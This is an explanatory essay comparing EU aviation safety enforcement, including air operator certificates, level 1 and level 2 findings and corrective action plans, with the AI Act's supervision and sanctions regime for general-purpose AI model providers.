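# Aviation findings and AI Act sanctions: enforcing safety rules with and without a licence

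## Permission to fly and permission to sell an AI model

European Union law regulates both airlines and the developers of large AI models for safety, but only airlines need permission to enter the market. An airline must obtain a certificate from an aviation authority before it carries paying passengers, and it keeps that certificate only while it complies with the safety rules. An AI developer can put a new model on sale in the EU without a certificate, whenever it chooses, but it has legal duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises its compliance. Both regimes have sanctions for companies that break the rules, but how much a sanction affects a company depends a good deal on whether the company needed permission to operate.

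### The air operator certificate

An airline's permission to fly is called an air operator certificate, or AOC. It covers commercial air transport, which means carrying passengers or cargo for payment. Its legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the European Union's basic law on civil aviation safety. Under Article 30, some aircraft operators make a declaration that they have the ability and the means to meet the rules, while others must hold a certificate. The Commission specifies in detailed rules which of the two each activity requires, according to its nature and risk. Airlines need the certificate, and before their first commercial flight they must satisfy an authority, which issues it only when the applicant "has demonstrated that it complies" with the operating rules.

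*5 phases to an AOC* (2024), a leaflet for applicants from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), shows how much proof an airline must give to get an air operator certificate. The applicant first meets EASA staff in Cologne and explains how it will organise and finance the airline, and which aircraft it will fly where. At least 90 days before it wants to start, it files a formal application, with checklists showing how it complies with each requirement. It may submit the operations manuals later, but no later than 60 days before the start. Inspectors then review the documents, and the next phase can't begin until the applicant has corrected whatever is missing or wrong. In that phase, inspectors watch staff at work, review the facilities and crew rosters, and observe demonstration flights over the proposed routes. EASA issues the certificate only once the applicant has corrected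 every non-compliance, so an unprepared company can wait much longer than 90 days.

As well as an AOC, an airline needs an operating licence under a separate EU regulation, according to CCAA's *Commercial Air Transport (CAT)*, a guidance page from the Croatian aviation authority. For the licence, a national authority examines the company's financial, economic and legal position, while the AOC covers whether the airline can fly safely.

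An AOC has no fixed expiry date and stays valid as long as the airline complies with the rules, gives the authority access to check, and has not had the certificate revoked or surrendered it. The certificate states what the airline may do, and an airline that wants to do more has to apply again, normally 30 days ahead. An airline that wants approval to carry dangerous goods, for instance, is first audited on its own premises. Under Article 30, if the airline no longer complies, the authority may limit what the certificate allows, suspend it until the airline has corrected the problem, or revoke it.

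In most cases one body handles certification, oversight and enforcement. Article 62 of the European Union's aviation regulation gives these tasks to the national aviation authority of the country where the airline has its principal place of business. That is the country of its head office or registered office, provided that the airline also runs its main financial functions and operational control from there. The regulation requires oversight to be continuous and prioritised by risk. Member states must keep their authorities independent in technical decisions and give them enough staff and money.

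EASA can take over the role if a member state asks it to, or if an airline with a substantial share of its staff and facilities in several member states asks for EASA as its supervisor. Whichever body holds the role is the airline's competent authority. The certificate it issues is valid in every member state without further checks, so an airline has to satisfy only one supervisor, and only that supervisor can end its right to fly.

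### Selling a model without prior approval

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, has no equivalent of the AOC for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. As a working test, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps.

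The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 2, they apply wherever the company is based, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains "placing on the market" as first making the model available in the Union, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an interface for other companies' software. A model that a company runs only internally can also fall under the Act if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

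The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require a provider to obtain approval before first making a model available. Other parts of the Act do use advance checks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, responsible for assessing certain high-risk AI systems before their launch. In the Act, an AI system is a finished application, such as a face-recognition tool, and may contain a general-purpose model. The new check applies to some systems that a provider builds on its own model, but the provider can still sell the model itself without one.

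What the provider owes instead begins with four duties in Article 53. In the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text as amended by the Omnibus, they are:

- to write technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what its evaluations found, and to keep it up to date;
- to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
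- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training, on a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation is roughly what an airline's manuals are to an aviation authority. An airline submits its manuals and waits while inspectors read them, whereas a model provider keeps its documentation ready and supplies it when the AI Office or a national authority requests it, which may happen long after the launch or not at all. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

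Article 54 also requires companies from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's table of the duties, lists this requirement for both ordinary and systemic-risk models. The representative gives the Commission a contact in the EU. An aviation authority rarely needs such a contact for an airline it has certified, since the airline by definition has its head office or registered office in the country.

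### Models with systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause in the Union. The legal definition, printed alongside the provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives more concrete examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

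The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two routes into this class. The first is for models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The second is for models below that threshold that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The computing threshold is a crude measure, since a more efficient training method can produce the same capabilities with less computation. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and the Commission is reviewing it.

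According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, another law firm's copy of the text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. If the provider doesn't do so and the Commission finds out about the model, the Commission may designate it anyway. A provider can contest the label, but under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them, it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation that went into it. The notification is the closest thing the regime has to an airline's application, and the provider can send it before the model is finished. But the provider is only informing the Commission that a model exists or is on its way,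 and does not need a favourable reply to sell it.

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 adds four duties to those in Articles 53 and 54. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, it must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using the model. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and it must protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Most of these duties would be familiar to an aviation inspector, because an airline also has to manage its own risks, but an airline has to convince an inspector that its arrangements work before it opens for business.

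### What the Code of Practice is for

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or what makes a risk acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up, fills in some of that detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers, while its safety and security chapter concerns only those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

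A signatory can thus point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties. Providers that haven't signed have the same duties, but they must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance unless they follow a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard from the European standards bodies that gives a formal presumption of conformity.

The Code is not a licence. The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus regulation describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and note that they give no presumption of conformity. For that reason, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and left it to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A provider that leaves the Code loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act. It can still sell its model, and the Commission has no signature it could revoke to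 take the model off the market.

### When the duties and the powers began

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies whose models were already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, so for a year providers of new models had binding obligations but the Commission could not yet penalise them. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it intends to keep using these dialogues as its first tool.

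The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the enforcement powers over models. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay enforcement for model providers. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only the paragraph on assessing codes of practice, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* keeps 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for models.

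Supervision of models is also more centralised than supervision of airlines. The Commission has sole authority over model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office, while national authorities deal with many of the AI systems that other companies build on the models. The Office has no applications to work from, so it relies on notifications from providers, information it requests and reports from others. It runs one channel for whistleblowers who work with providers and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

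### Taking back a permission, or prohibiting a sale

This changes what an authority has to do when a company stops complying. An airline needs an air operator certificate (AOC) from an authority for every commercial flight. The authority can therefore stop these flights by suspending or revoking the AOC, without drafting a separate ban for each route or aircraft. Aviation authorities have this power when they grade breaches, from those that call for immediate action to those that an airline has time to correct.

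A model provider does not need permission to sell a model. The Commission can fine the provider, and under *Article 93* of the AI Act it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Either way, it is acting against a business that is already running, perhaps with millions of users and with other companies' products depending on the model. Providers do carry part of the burden of proof, for example when they contest the systemic-risk label or decline to follow the Code. But if the Commission is slow or unsure of its evidence, the model stays on sale in the meantime, whereas an airline cannot fly while its application is delayed for the same reasons.

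## Classifying a breach by its seriousness

When an inspector discovers that an airline has broken a safety rule, the aviation authority records the breach in writing as a finding and gives it one of two grades based on its seriousness. A level 1 finding obliges the authority to act at once, and a level 2 finding gives the airline time to correct the problem. The AI Act has no such grades for model providers. It lists the conduct that the European Commission can fine, and requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach is only when setting the amount of the fine.

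### The tests for level 1 and level 2

The grades come from ARO.GEN.350, in the part of Regulation 965/2012 that governs how authorities supervise airlines. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* gives the text that the United Kingdom kept when it left the EU, with the CAA replacing the competent authority. Clause (a) requires the authority to have a system for analysing how much each finding matters for safety. It contains no scoring table or worked examples, so it leaves the method to the authority.

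The authority must issue a level 1 finding under clause (b) for any significant non-compliance that "lowers safety or seriously hazards flight safety". The airline may have breached EU aviation law, the terms of a certificate or declaration, or its own procedures and manuals. An airline that writes stricter procedures than the law requires can therefore receive a finding for ignoring them.

Clause (c) applies to the same three sources of obligation, but a level 2 finding needs only a non-compliance that "could lower safety or hazard flight safety", even if it isn't significant. Neither level requires an accident or even a near miss. Suppose an airline has no record of a pilot's last simulator check. Level 2 looks right if the pilot passed the check and the office lost the form, but an inspector has good grounds for level 1 if the pilot never took the check and has been flying passengers for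 months.

Read literally, the two tests overlap, because a breach that lowers safety is also one that could lower it. A breach that could not affect safety, such as an out-of-date postal address in a manual, meets neither test.

EASA has drafted new wording that removes the overlap but not the gap. In EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…*, a level 2 finding is a non-compliance that is "not classified as a level 1 finding" and could lower safety. "Endangers" replaces "hazards", and clause (a) gains two stated purposes, to restore compliance and to prevent the same breach from recurring. The draft is probably not yet law. *Høringstekst* (2026), a consultation paper from Luftfartstilsynet, the Norwegian aviation authority, says that the Commission still had to consider and adopt the proposal, and invites comments until 10 April 2026. The latest amendment on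 EASA's list for the regulation appeared the same day, which is very early for it to be this one.

Some aviation rules add a third category, the observation, below the two levels. UK CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, the equivalent rule for aircraft maintenance organisations, allows one when something works badly, when something might lead to a non-compliance later, or when the inspector has a suggestion that would improve safety. The authority must put the observation in writing and keep a record, but the rule attaches no deadline to it. The same rule makes every non-compliance that isn't level 1 a level 2 finding, however minor. Neither the existing rule for airlines nor EASA's draft includes observations.

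### Four breaches that are always level 1

For four kinds of breach, clause (b) removes the choice of grade. The authority must issue a level 1 finding if an airline:

- refuses it access to the airline's facilities during normal operating hours, after two written requests;
- obtains its certificate, or keeps it valid, by falsifying documents;
- commits malpractice with the certificate or uses it fraudulently;
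- has no accountable manager, the executive who answers to the authority for the airline's compliance and controls the money to pay for it.

Even an airline with excellent pilots and well-maintained aircraft could commit any of these breaches. They are serious because they damage supervision. An authority that can't enter the building, or has been reading forged records, no longer knows whether the airline is safe, and if there is no accountable manager, it has nobody to hold responsible.

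These breaches are also easier to classify than most. An inspector can establish that an airline refused two written requests without estimating the probability of a crash. "Malpractice" is vaguer, and so easier to dispute.

### What depends on the grade

The grade determines what the authority must do next. After a level 1 finding, it must prohibit or limit the activities concerned and may also have to act against the airline's certificate. After a level 2 finding, it gives the airline a period to correct the breach, initially three months at most, and raises the finding to level 1 if the airline misses the deadline. An authority reluctant to confront its country's largest airline therefore can't lawfully record a level 1 finding and then do nothing, although it may be tempted to record a level 2 finding instead.

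There is a slower effect too, on how often the airline faces a full round of checks. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) sets an oversight planning cycle of no more than 24 months, which includes audits, inspections and meetings with the accountable manager. The authority can shorten the cycle if it has evidence that the airline's safety performance has declined. It can also extend it to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months, the airline has met four conditions:

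- it has shown that it identifies hazards and manages the risks effectively;
- it has shown that it has full control over changes to its operations;
- it has received no level 1 findings;
- it has made every correction within the period that the authority accepted or extended.

A further extension, to 48 months, is possible if the airline also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority.

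Under these conditions, a single level 1 finding rules out a longer cycle for two years, even if the airline corrected the problem the next day. An airline with thirty level 2 findings could still qualify for a 36-month cycle if it corrected them all on time, but one late correction would disqualify it. This gives airlines a reason to correct small problems quickly, but also to argue with inspectors about whether a breach is really level 1.

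### How common each grade is

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, also sorts its findings into level 1 and level 2. According to LatestLY's *DGCA Audit Flags Findings Across Indian Airlines*, the audit results it released in July 2025 included 57 findings at Alliance Air and 51 at Air India. Airline Routes & Ground Services' *Air India cited for 51 safety violations in annual aviation audit* reports that seven of Air India's findings were level 1. Experts cited by LatestLY say the usual response time for a level 1 finding is a week. The European rule, as written, is stricter because it requires the authority to restrict the activity immediately.

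European figures are available for ramp inspections, which are checks on parked aircraft, mostly ones that another country's authority supervises. These inspections use a separate scale with three categories, in which the order is reversed and category 3 is the most serious. EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026) covers 10,683 inspections by 48 states, which produced 9,844 findings: 4,754 in category 1, 3,048 in category 2 and 2,042, or about a fifth, in category 3. That share is a poor guide to how often audits of whole airlines lead to level 1 findings, because a ramp inspector looks at one aircraft on one day.

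Raw counts of findings are a poor way to compare airlines. Alliance Air had 57 findings and Air India had 51, but Alliance Air is a regional carrier with a much smaller operation. The count also depends on how authorities inspect. EASA's *Annex x to ED Decision 2026/XXX/R* (2026), which is draft guidance for authorities, reports that demonstration flights and in-flight inspections have often revealed breaches that an audit on the airline's premises could not, including some that mattered for safety. An authority that inspects more flights will probably record more findings, even if its airlines are no worse.

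### Article 101 of the AI Act

The AI Act approaches breaches from the other end, by listing what the Commission can punish. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out four kinds of conduct:

- (a) infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, which include the duties in Articles 53 and 55;
- (b) failing to comply with a request for a document or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
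- (c) failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93, such as restricting a model;
- (d) failing to give the Commission access to a model so that it can evaluate it.

All four have the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

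Three of the four kinds, (b) to (d), concern a provider's dealings with its supervisor, and two of them resemble aviation's automatic level 1 findings. Refusing access to a model is close to refusing access to an airline's facilities, and supplying false information is close to falsifying documents. Fraudulent use of a certificate, another such finding, has no counterpart because a model provider has no certificate to misuse. Aviation law puts refusing access and falsifying documents in its most serious grade, whereas Article 101 lists the equivalent conduct alongside every other infringement, with the same maximum fine.

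The table classifies four hypothetical breaches by a provider, first under aviation's tests, as if the provider were an airline, and then under Article 101.

| Invented breach | Aviation's tests | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| **Late document:** the provider sends complete and accurate technical documentation three weeks after the AI Office's deadline | Level 2 at most: the delay could hide a problem, but it hasn't made the model less safe | (b), failure to comply with a request |
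| **Weak risk assessment:** the provider of a systemic-risk model never tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks | Level 2 if the omission could lower safety; level 1 if it is significant and has lowered safety | (a), infringement of Article 55 |
| **False information:** the provider alters its test results before sending them to the AI Office | Level 1, by analogy with falsifying documents to keep a certificate | (b), incorrect information |
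| **Refused access:** the provider turns down two written requests to let the Commission evaluate the model | Level 1 automatically | (d), failure to give access |

The late document and the altered test results are at opposite ends of aviation's scale, yet both fall under letter (b), because Article 101 groups breaches by the obligation broken and doesn't rank them. The Commission can still impose a heavy fine for the altered results and a small one, or none, for the delay. But it would decide this at the end of the proceedings, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and giving it a chance to respond. In aviation, the authority grades a breach at the start, and the grade determines what the authority does in the meantime.

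Both situations could plausibly arise. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, so some providers have already had to answer one. Providing access can also involve more than opening an office to inspectors. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft procedural rules allowed it to require access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. A provider might resist handing over its weights for commercial or security reasons that an airline wouldn't have for keeping inspectors out of a hangar.

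Fault also matters more under the AI Act. Aviation's general tests concern the effect on safety, and an airline can receive a level 1 finding for an honest mistake. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The provider with the weak risk assessment might argue that it used the best methods available and that nobody knew at the time that those methods missed something. If the Commission accepted this, it could not fine the provider, however dangerous the model turned out to be, but it could still request a measure under Article 93. If the provider then ignored the measure, it would commit a new breach under letter (c). This somewhat resembles how an uncorrected level 2 finding rises to level 1, except that the maximum fine stays the same.

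The other important difference is that an aviation authority "shall" act on a level 1 finding, while the Commission "may" impose a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the Commission's other options, which include requesting information, evaluating the model and requiring corrective measures. The Commission will presumably choose stronger measures for breaches it considers more serious, but Article 101 doesn't tie types of breach to types of response. The implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 mainly adds procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a non-profit organisation's summary, covers subjects such as the selection of experts, access to the file and limitation periods.

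### Where inspectors' judgement differs

Aviation's grades are less precise than they look. Outside the four automatic cases, the level depends on how an inspector interprets "significant", "seriously" and "could". With the missing simulator check, one inspector might stop at the missing form, while another might ask for the flight roster and discover that the pilot was never checked. They would then grade the same gap in the records differently.

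National authorities also differ in how they handle findings. EASA regularly inspects the authorities, and its draft guidance reports that these visits uncovered numerous non-compliances in the management of findings. Some authorities planned their inspections of airlines with a risk-based model that left out fleet size or the number of flights, so some airlines received flight inspections out of proportion to their activity. These results concern follow-up and planning, and they don't measure how often two inspectors disagree about a grade. Still, if authorities vary this much in tasks with fairly clear instructions, their grading is unlikely to be more uniform.

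When inspectors in one member state discover a breach by an airline from another, EASA's draft rule requires them to inform the airline's home authority and indicate the level of the finding. Sharing the level may make grading more consistent over time, but it can also expose disagreements between authorities. The draft guidance describes a related problem, in which an airline receives safety-relevant findings at a foreign airport but its home authority sees no legal obligation to schedule extra checks. EASA proposes that authorities should promptly carry out additional audits or inspections when they learn of a significant decline in an airline's compliance or safety performance.

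Another weakness is that ARO.GEN.350 grades findings one at a time. Twenty small lapses in training records may each be level 2, but together they are a sign that nobody at the airline is managing training. Under the guidance on ramp inspections, several category 2 findings can in exceptional cases justify the stronger action that normally follows a category 3 finding, requiring corrections before the aircraft flies. ARO.GEN.350 has no equivalent provision. An inspector can compensate for this by writing a separate finding about the airline's management system, but that again depends on the inspector.

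### Grading risks that are hard to measure

Whether the AI Act would benefit from similar grades depends partly on how well anyone can measure the risks. Aviation inspectors know roughly, from decades of accident investigations, what happens when crews are exhausted or maintenance is late. Most of the systemic risks in the AI Act, such as loss of control over a model, have no comparable record. To classify the table's weak risk assessment as level 1, the AI Office would have to show that the missing test had lowered safety, which is difficult without knowing what the test would have found. The Office could run its own evaluation of the model, but evaluation methods are still developing and the provider could dispute the result.

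The level 2 test has the opposite problem. Almost any breach of Article 55 "could lower safety" and would therefore be at least level 2. If officials instead graded breaches by the worst harm that might follow, they could put nearly all of them in level 1. In both cases, the grade would not help them decide which breach to deal with first.

Some form of grading would still be useful. Providers would know in advance which breaches lead to immediate action, and the Commission would find it harder to put off a serious case. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of this size has to prioritise cases, and without published grades providers and the public can't easily see how it does so.

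The automatic level 1 findings would be the easiest part to adopt, because they don't require anyone to measure a risk. The Commission could announce, for example, that it will always open proceedings when a provider falsifies test results or refuses a second written request for access. For the duties in Article 55, it could grade departures from the provider's own written safety procedures, much as aviation inspectors issue findings when an airline ignores its manuals. An official can check whether a provider ran a promised test, even if nobody knows exactly how much the test reduces the risk. But a provider could protect itself by promising very little. An airline has less scope to do this, because inspectors review its manuals before they issue the certificate.

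## Getting the breach corrected

After a level 2 finding, an airline normally keeps flying while it corrects the problem. Under the European Commission's Regulation 965/2012, its certificate stays valid only while it complies with the rules, "taking into account" the procedure for handling findings, so an open finding doesn't end its right to fly as long as it is dealing with the problem. If the airline has no acceptable plan or misses its deadline, the authority must raise the finding to level 1 and restrict the activity. The AI Act also lets the Commission tell a model provider to correct a breach, but it sets no standard period for doing so and no automatic consequence for failing to.

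### From written notice to closure

The process starts when the authority writes to the airline to communicate the finding and request corrective action, as ARO.GEN.350 requires. Under the CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*, which is UK guidance, the period for correction should run from the date of that letter, not the day of the inspection.

Under ORO.GEN.150, the matching rule for operators, the airline must then identify the root cause of the breach, define a corrective action plan, and show to the authority's satisfaction that it has carried out the plan.

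The root cause is the underlying reason for the breach. If a training certificate is missing, the immediate cause may be that a clerk forgot to file it, and the root cause may be that nobody at the airline was responsible for checking the files. The CAA's *GM1 CAMO.A.150 Findings*, guidance for the organisations that manage aircraft maintenance, advises them to focus more on why a breach happened than on who caused it, and warns that tracing a single chain of events may not capture the problem's complexity. EASA's draft revision of the airline rules takes the same approach and would require airlines to identify contributing factors as well as root causes. An airline would also have to tell its ground-handling contractors what it is doing about a breach that directly affects their safety risks or responsibilities.

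ORO.GEN.150 doesn't prescribe what a plan must contain. Under the CAA's equivalent guidance for companies that design and produce aircraft, *AMC1 21.A.125B(a)(3)*, the plan should include a correction of the immediate problem, corrective action to stop it from happening again, and a schedule for both. The company should submit the plan for acceptance before carrying it out. Retrieving a lost certificate is a correction, whereas corrective action, as CAA slides define it, eliminates or mitigates the root cause and prevents a recurrence.

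The authority assesses the plan and accepts it if it is sufficient to address the breach. It also sets the correction period, which must suit the nature of the finding and can't initially exceed three months. When the period ends, the authority may extend it if the nature of the finding justifies this and the two sides have agreed on a satisfactory plan. The rule sets no maximum length for an extension. Once the airline has shown that it has done the work, the authority closes the finding and records the corrective action and the closing date.

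### How a level 2 finding becomes level 1

If an airline does not submit an acceptable plan, or does not carry out the plan within the accepted or extended period, the finding "shall be raised to a level 1 finding" under the UK CAA's version of the rule. The EU draft keeps the same wording. The authority must then treat the finding like any other level 1 finding and restrict the activity at once.

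The authority does not need new evidence of danger to do this. It let the airline continue on the understanding that the airline would correct the problem, and after a missed deadline it has much less reason to expect a correction, even though a missing training record is no more dangerous the day after the deadline than the day before.

ARO.GEN.350 is clearer about when a late correction triggers escalation than about when a bad plan does. It sets no separate deadline for submitting the plan and doesn't specify how many inadequate drafts amount to a failure. An authority could therefore spend most of the three months exchanging drafts with an airline before it had to decide whether to escalate. Escalation doesn't necessarily ground the airline, because the restriction has to be appropriate to the breach.

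### One finding with two outcomes

Suppose that on 1 March an inspector audits an invented airline, Alder Air, and asks for proof that its 60 cabin crew have taken their annual emergency training. The airline has to keep records that show its staff are qualified, but it can't produce them for 14 of the crew. Attendance lists from the training contractor show that all 14 took the course, so the authority issues a level 2 finding. It sends the letter on 8 March and gives the airline the full three months, until 8 June, to correct the breach.

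Alder Air submits its plan on 6 April. The airline changed contractors the previous autumn. The old contractor had been filing the certificates, and nobody at the airline took over this task. The rostering software also didn't check whether a crew member's training was valid. The airline proposes to retrieve the 14 certificates by 30 April, put a named manager in charge of the files and, by 21 May, have the software block anyone without a valid record. The authority accepts the plan on 16 April.

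| Date | Alder Air carries out the plan | Alder Air carries out only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| **30 April** | It has retrieved the 14 certificates and appointed the manager | It has retrieved the 14 certificates but appointed nobody |
| **21 May** | The software blocks crew without a valid record | It postpones the software change to save money |
| **28 May** | It sends the authority the certificates and a test of the software | It sends the certificates and asks the authority to close the finding |
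| **4 June** | The inspector samples 20 other files, which are complete, and the authority closes the finding | The inspector samples 20 other files and discovers that five people have no record of training that fell due in May |
| **9 June** | No further action | The authority raises the finding to level 1 and prohibits the airline from rostering cabin crew without a valid record |
| **25 June** | No further action | The five people have taken the training again, the authority has audited it, and they return to work; the finding stays open until the software change is complete |

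If Alder Air only partly follows its plan, it corrects every gap the inspector listed in March but still ends up with a level 1 finding. The certificates closed the original gaps, but their cause remained and produced five new ones within weeks. Repeating the training before the five return to work follows the CAA's *GM1 ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*, under which the authority may need to ensure that further training takes place, and audit it, before an activity resumes.

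An extension would have been reasonable if, for example, the software supplier had been late. Alder Air could then have submitted a revised plan with a new date and a manual check of every roster until that date.

### Why corrected breaches come back

Many airlines and maintenance companies find root-cause analysis difficult. The CAA's *Root cause analysis*, a guide for airworthiness organisations, reports that the quality of their responses to findings varies considerably, which the CAA believes contributes to repeat findings. CAA slides quote a 2013 EASA proposal on maintenance organisations, which says that existing systems "quite often fail" to establish the root causes of significant occurrences, making the corrective actions ineffective. These are the regulators' own assessments, without figures, but both identify root-cause analysis as the problem.

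Sofema Aviation's note *EASA Compliance Audit* describes how this happens. An organisation decides that the root cause was human error, so it retrains the person, sends a reminder or amends a procedure. Its compliance department closes the finding when it sees the new procedure, without checking whether anyone follows it. Sometimes the middle managers know the real cause, such as too few staff, but don't have the budget to fix it. The note is practitioners' opinion from a company that sells training, but its explanation fits the regulators' complaints.

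Sofema recommends a follow-up audit 90 to 180 days after the correction, to see whether it has worked under normal conditions. This is hard to fit into the official timetable, so the authority often can't know whether the correction will last when it closes the finding. For example, if an airline has three months in total and spends two of them on the correction, the authority has to close the finding or extend the period long before the follow-up audit. The airline's own compliance staff can still do the audit later, as Sofema suggests, and the authority can look at the same subject again on its next visit.

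The CAA slides warn that an organisation may harm safety if it rushes its analysis to meet the three-month deadline and misses the root cause. That is a good argument for extending the deadline in complex cases, provided that the airline deals with the immediate risk first.

Extensions have a drawback too, because they leave the breach uncorrected for longer, but both sides have reasons to prefer them. An airline that finishes within an extended period still counts as punctual when the authority decides whether to inspect it less often. The authority avoids restricting an airline over what may look like paperwork. Strict escalation could therefore make some authorities more willing to extend a deadline or accept a weak plan. This probably happens at least sometimes, given that EASA has found many problems in how national authorities manage findings when it visits them.

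A repeat finding has no special status in ARO.GEN.350. If the same breach recurs a year after the finding is closed, the authority can issue another level 2 finding and allow up to three months to correct it. It can also treat the repetition itself as a breach, because airlines must have a management system that ensures corrective actions are effective. Sofema's note includes a model level 2 finding of this kind, for a company's failure to bring recurring problems to its senior management. EASA's draft would make preventing recurrence an explicit purpose of the authority's system for managing findings, but it wouldn't add a heavier consequence for repeats.

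### Correction under the AI Act

A model provider usually begins correcting a breach informally, through technical compliance dialogues with the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the dialogues before August 2026 were already intended to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. Wilson Sonsini reports that the dialogues may intensify now that the enforcement powers apply, and that the Office may use those powers if talks don't resolve its concerns. A provider may therefore correct a problem without receiving anything like a written finding. This can be quick, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know what the problem was or whether the provider corrected it.

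The formal route is Article 93, which the European Commission publishes as amended in July 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level;
- (c) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

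The word "request" is misleading, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, but it doesn't have to. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Act provides for a similar dialogue before the Commission asks for access to a model for an evaluation. A cautious AI Office could hold informal talks, then a structured dialogue about access, and then another about measures, before the provider had any new obligation to change its conduct.

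During a structured dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission may make these commitments binding by a decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

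A binding commitment is the AI Act's closest equivalent to an accepted corrective action plan, since in both cases the company proposes the solution and the authority decides whether it is good enough. But while every airline with a finding has to submit a plan, only a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments, and only to address a systemic risk. If the same provider had an inadequate copyright policy, it could promise to improve the policy, but the Commission couldn't make the promise binding under Article 93(3).

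Suppose the AI Office notices that a provider hasn't published the required summary of its training content. In aviation, a level 2 finding would lead to a letter, an analysis, a plan and an end date. Under the AI Act, the Office could raise the matter informally, begin a structured dialogue or wait. The Commission could then request publication under point (a), but no rule determines when it must.

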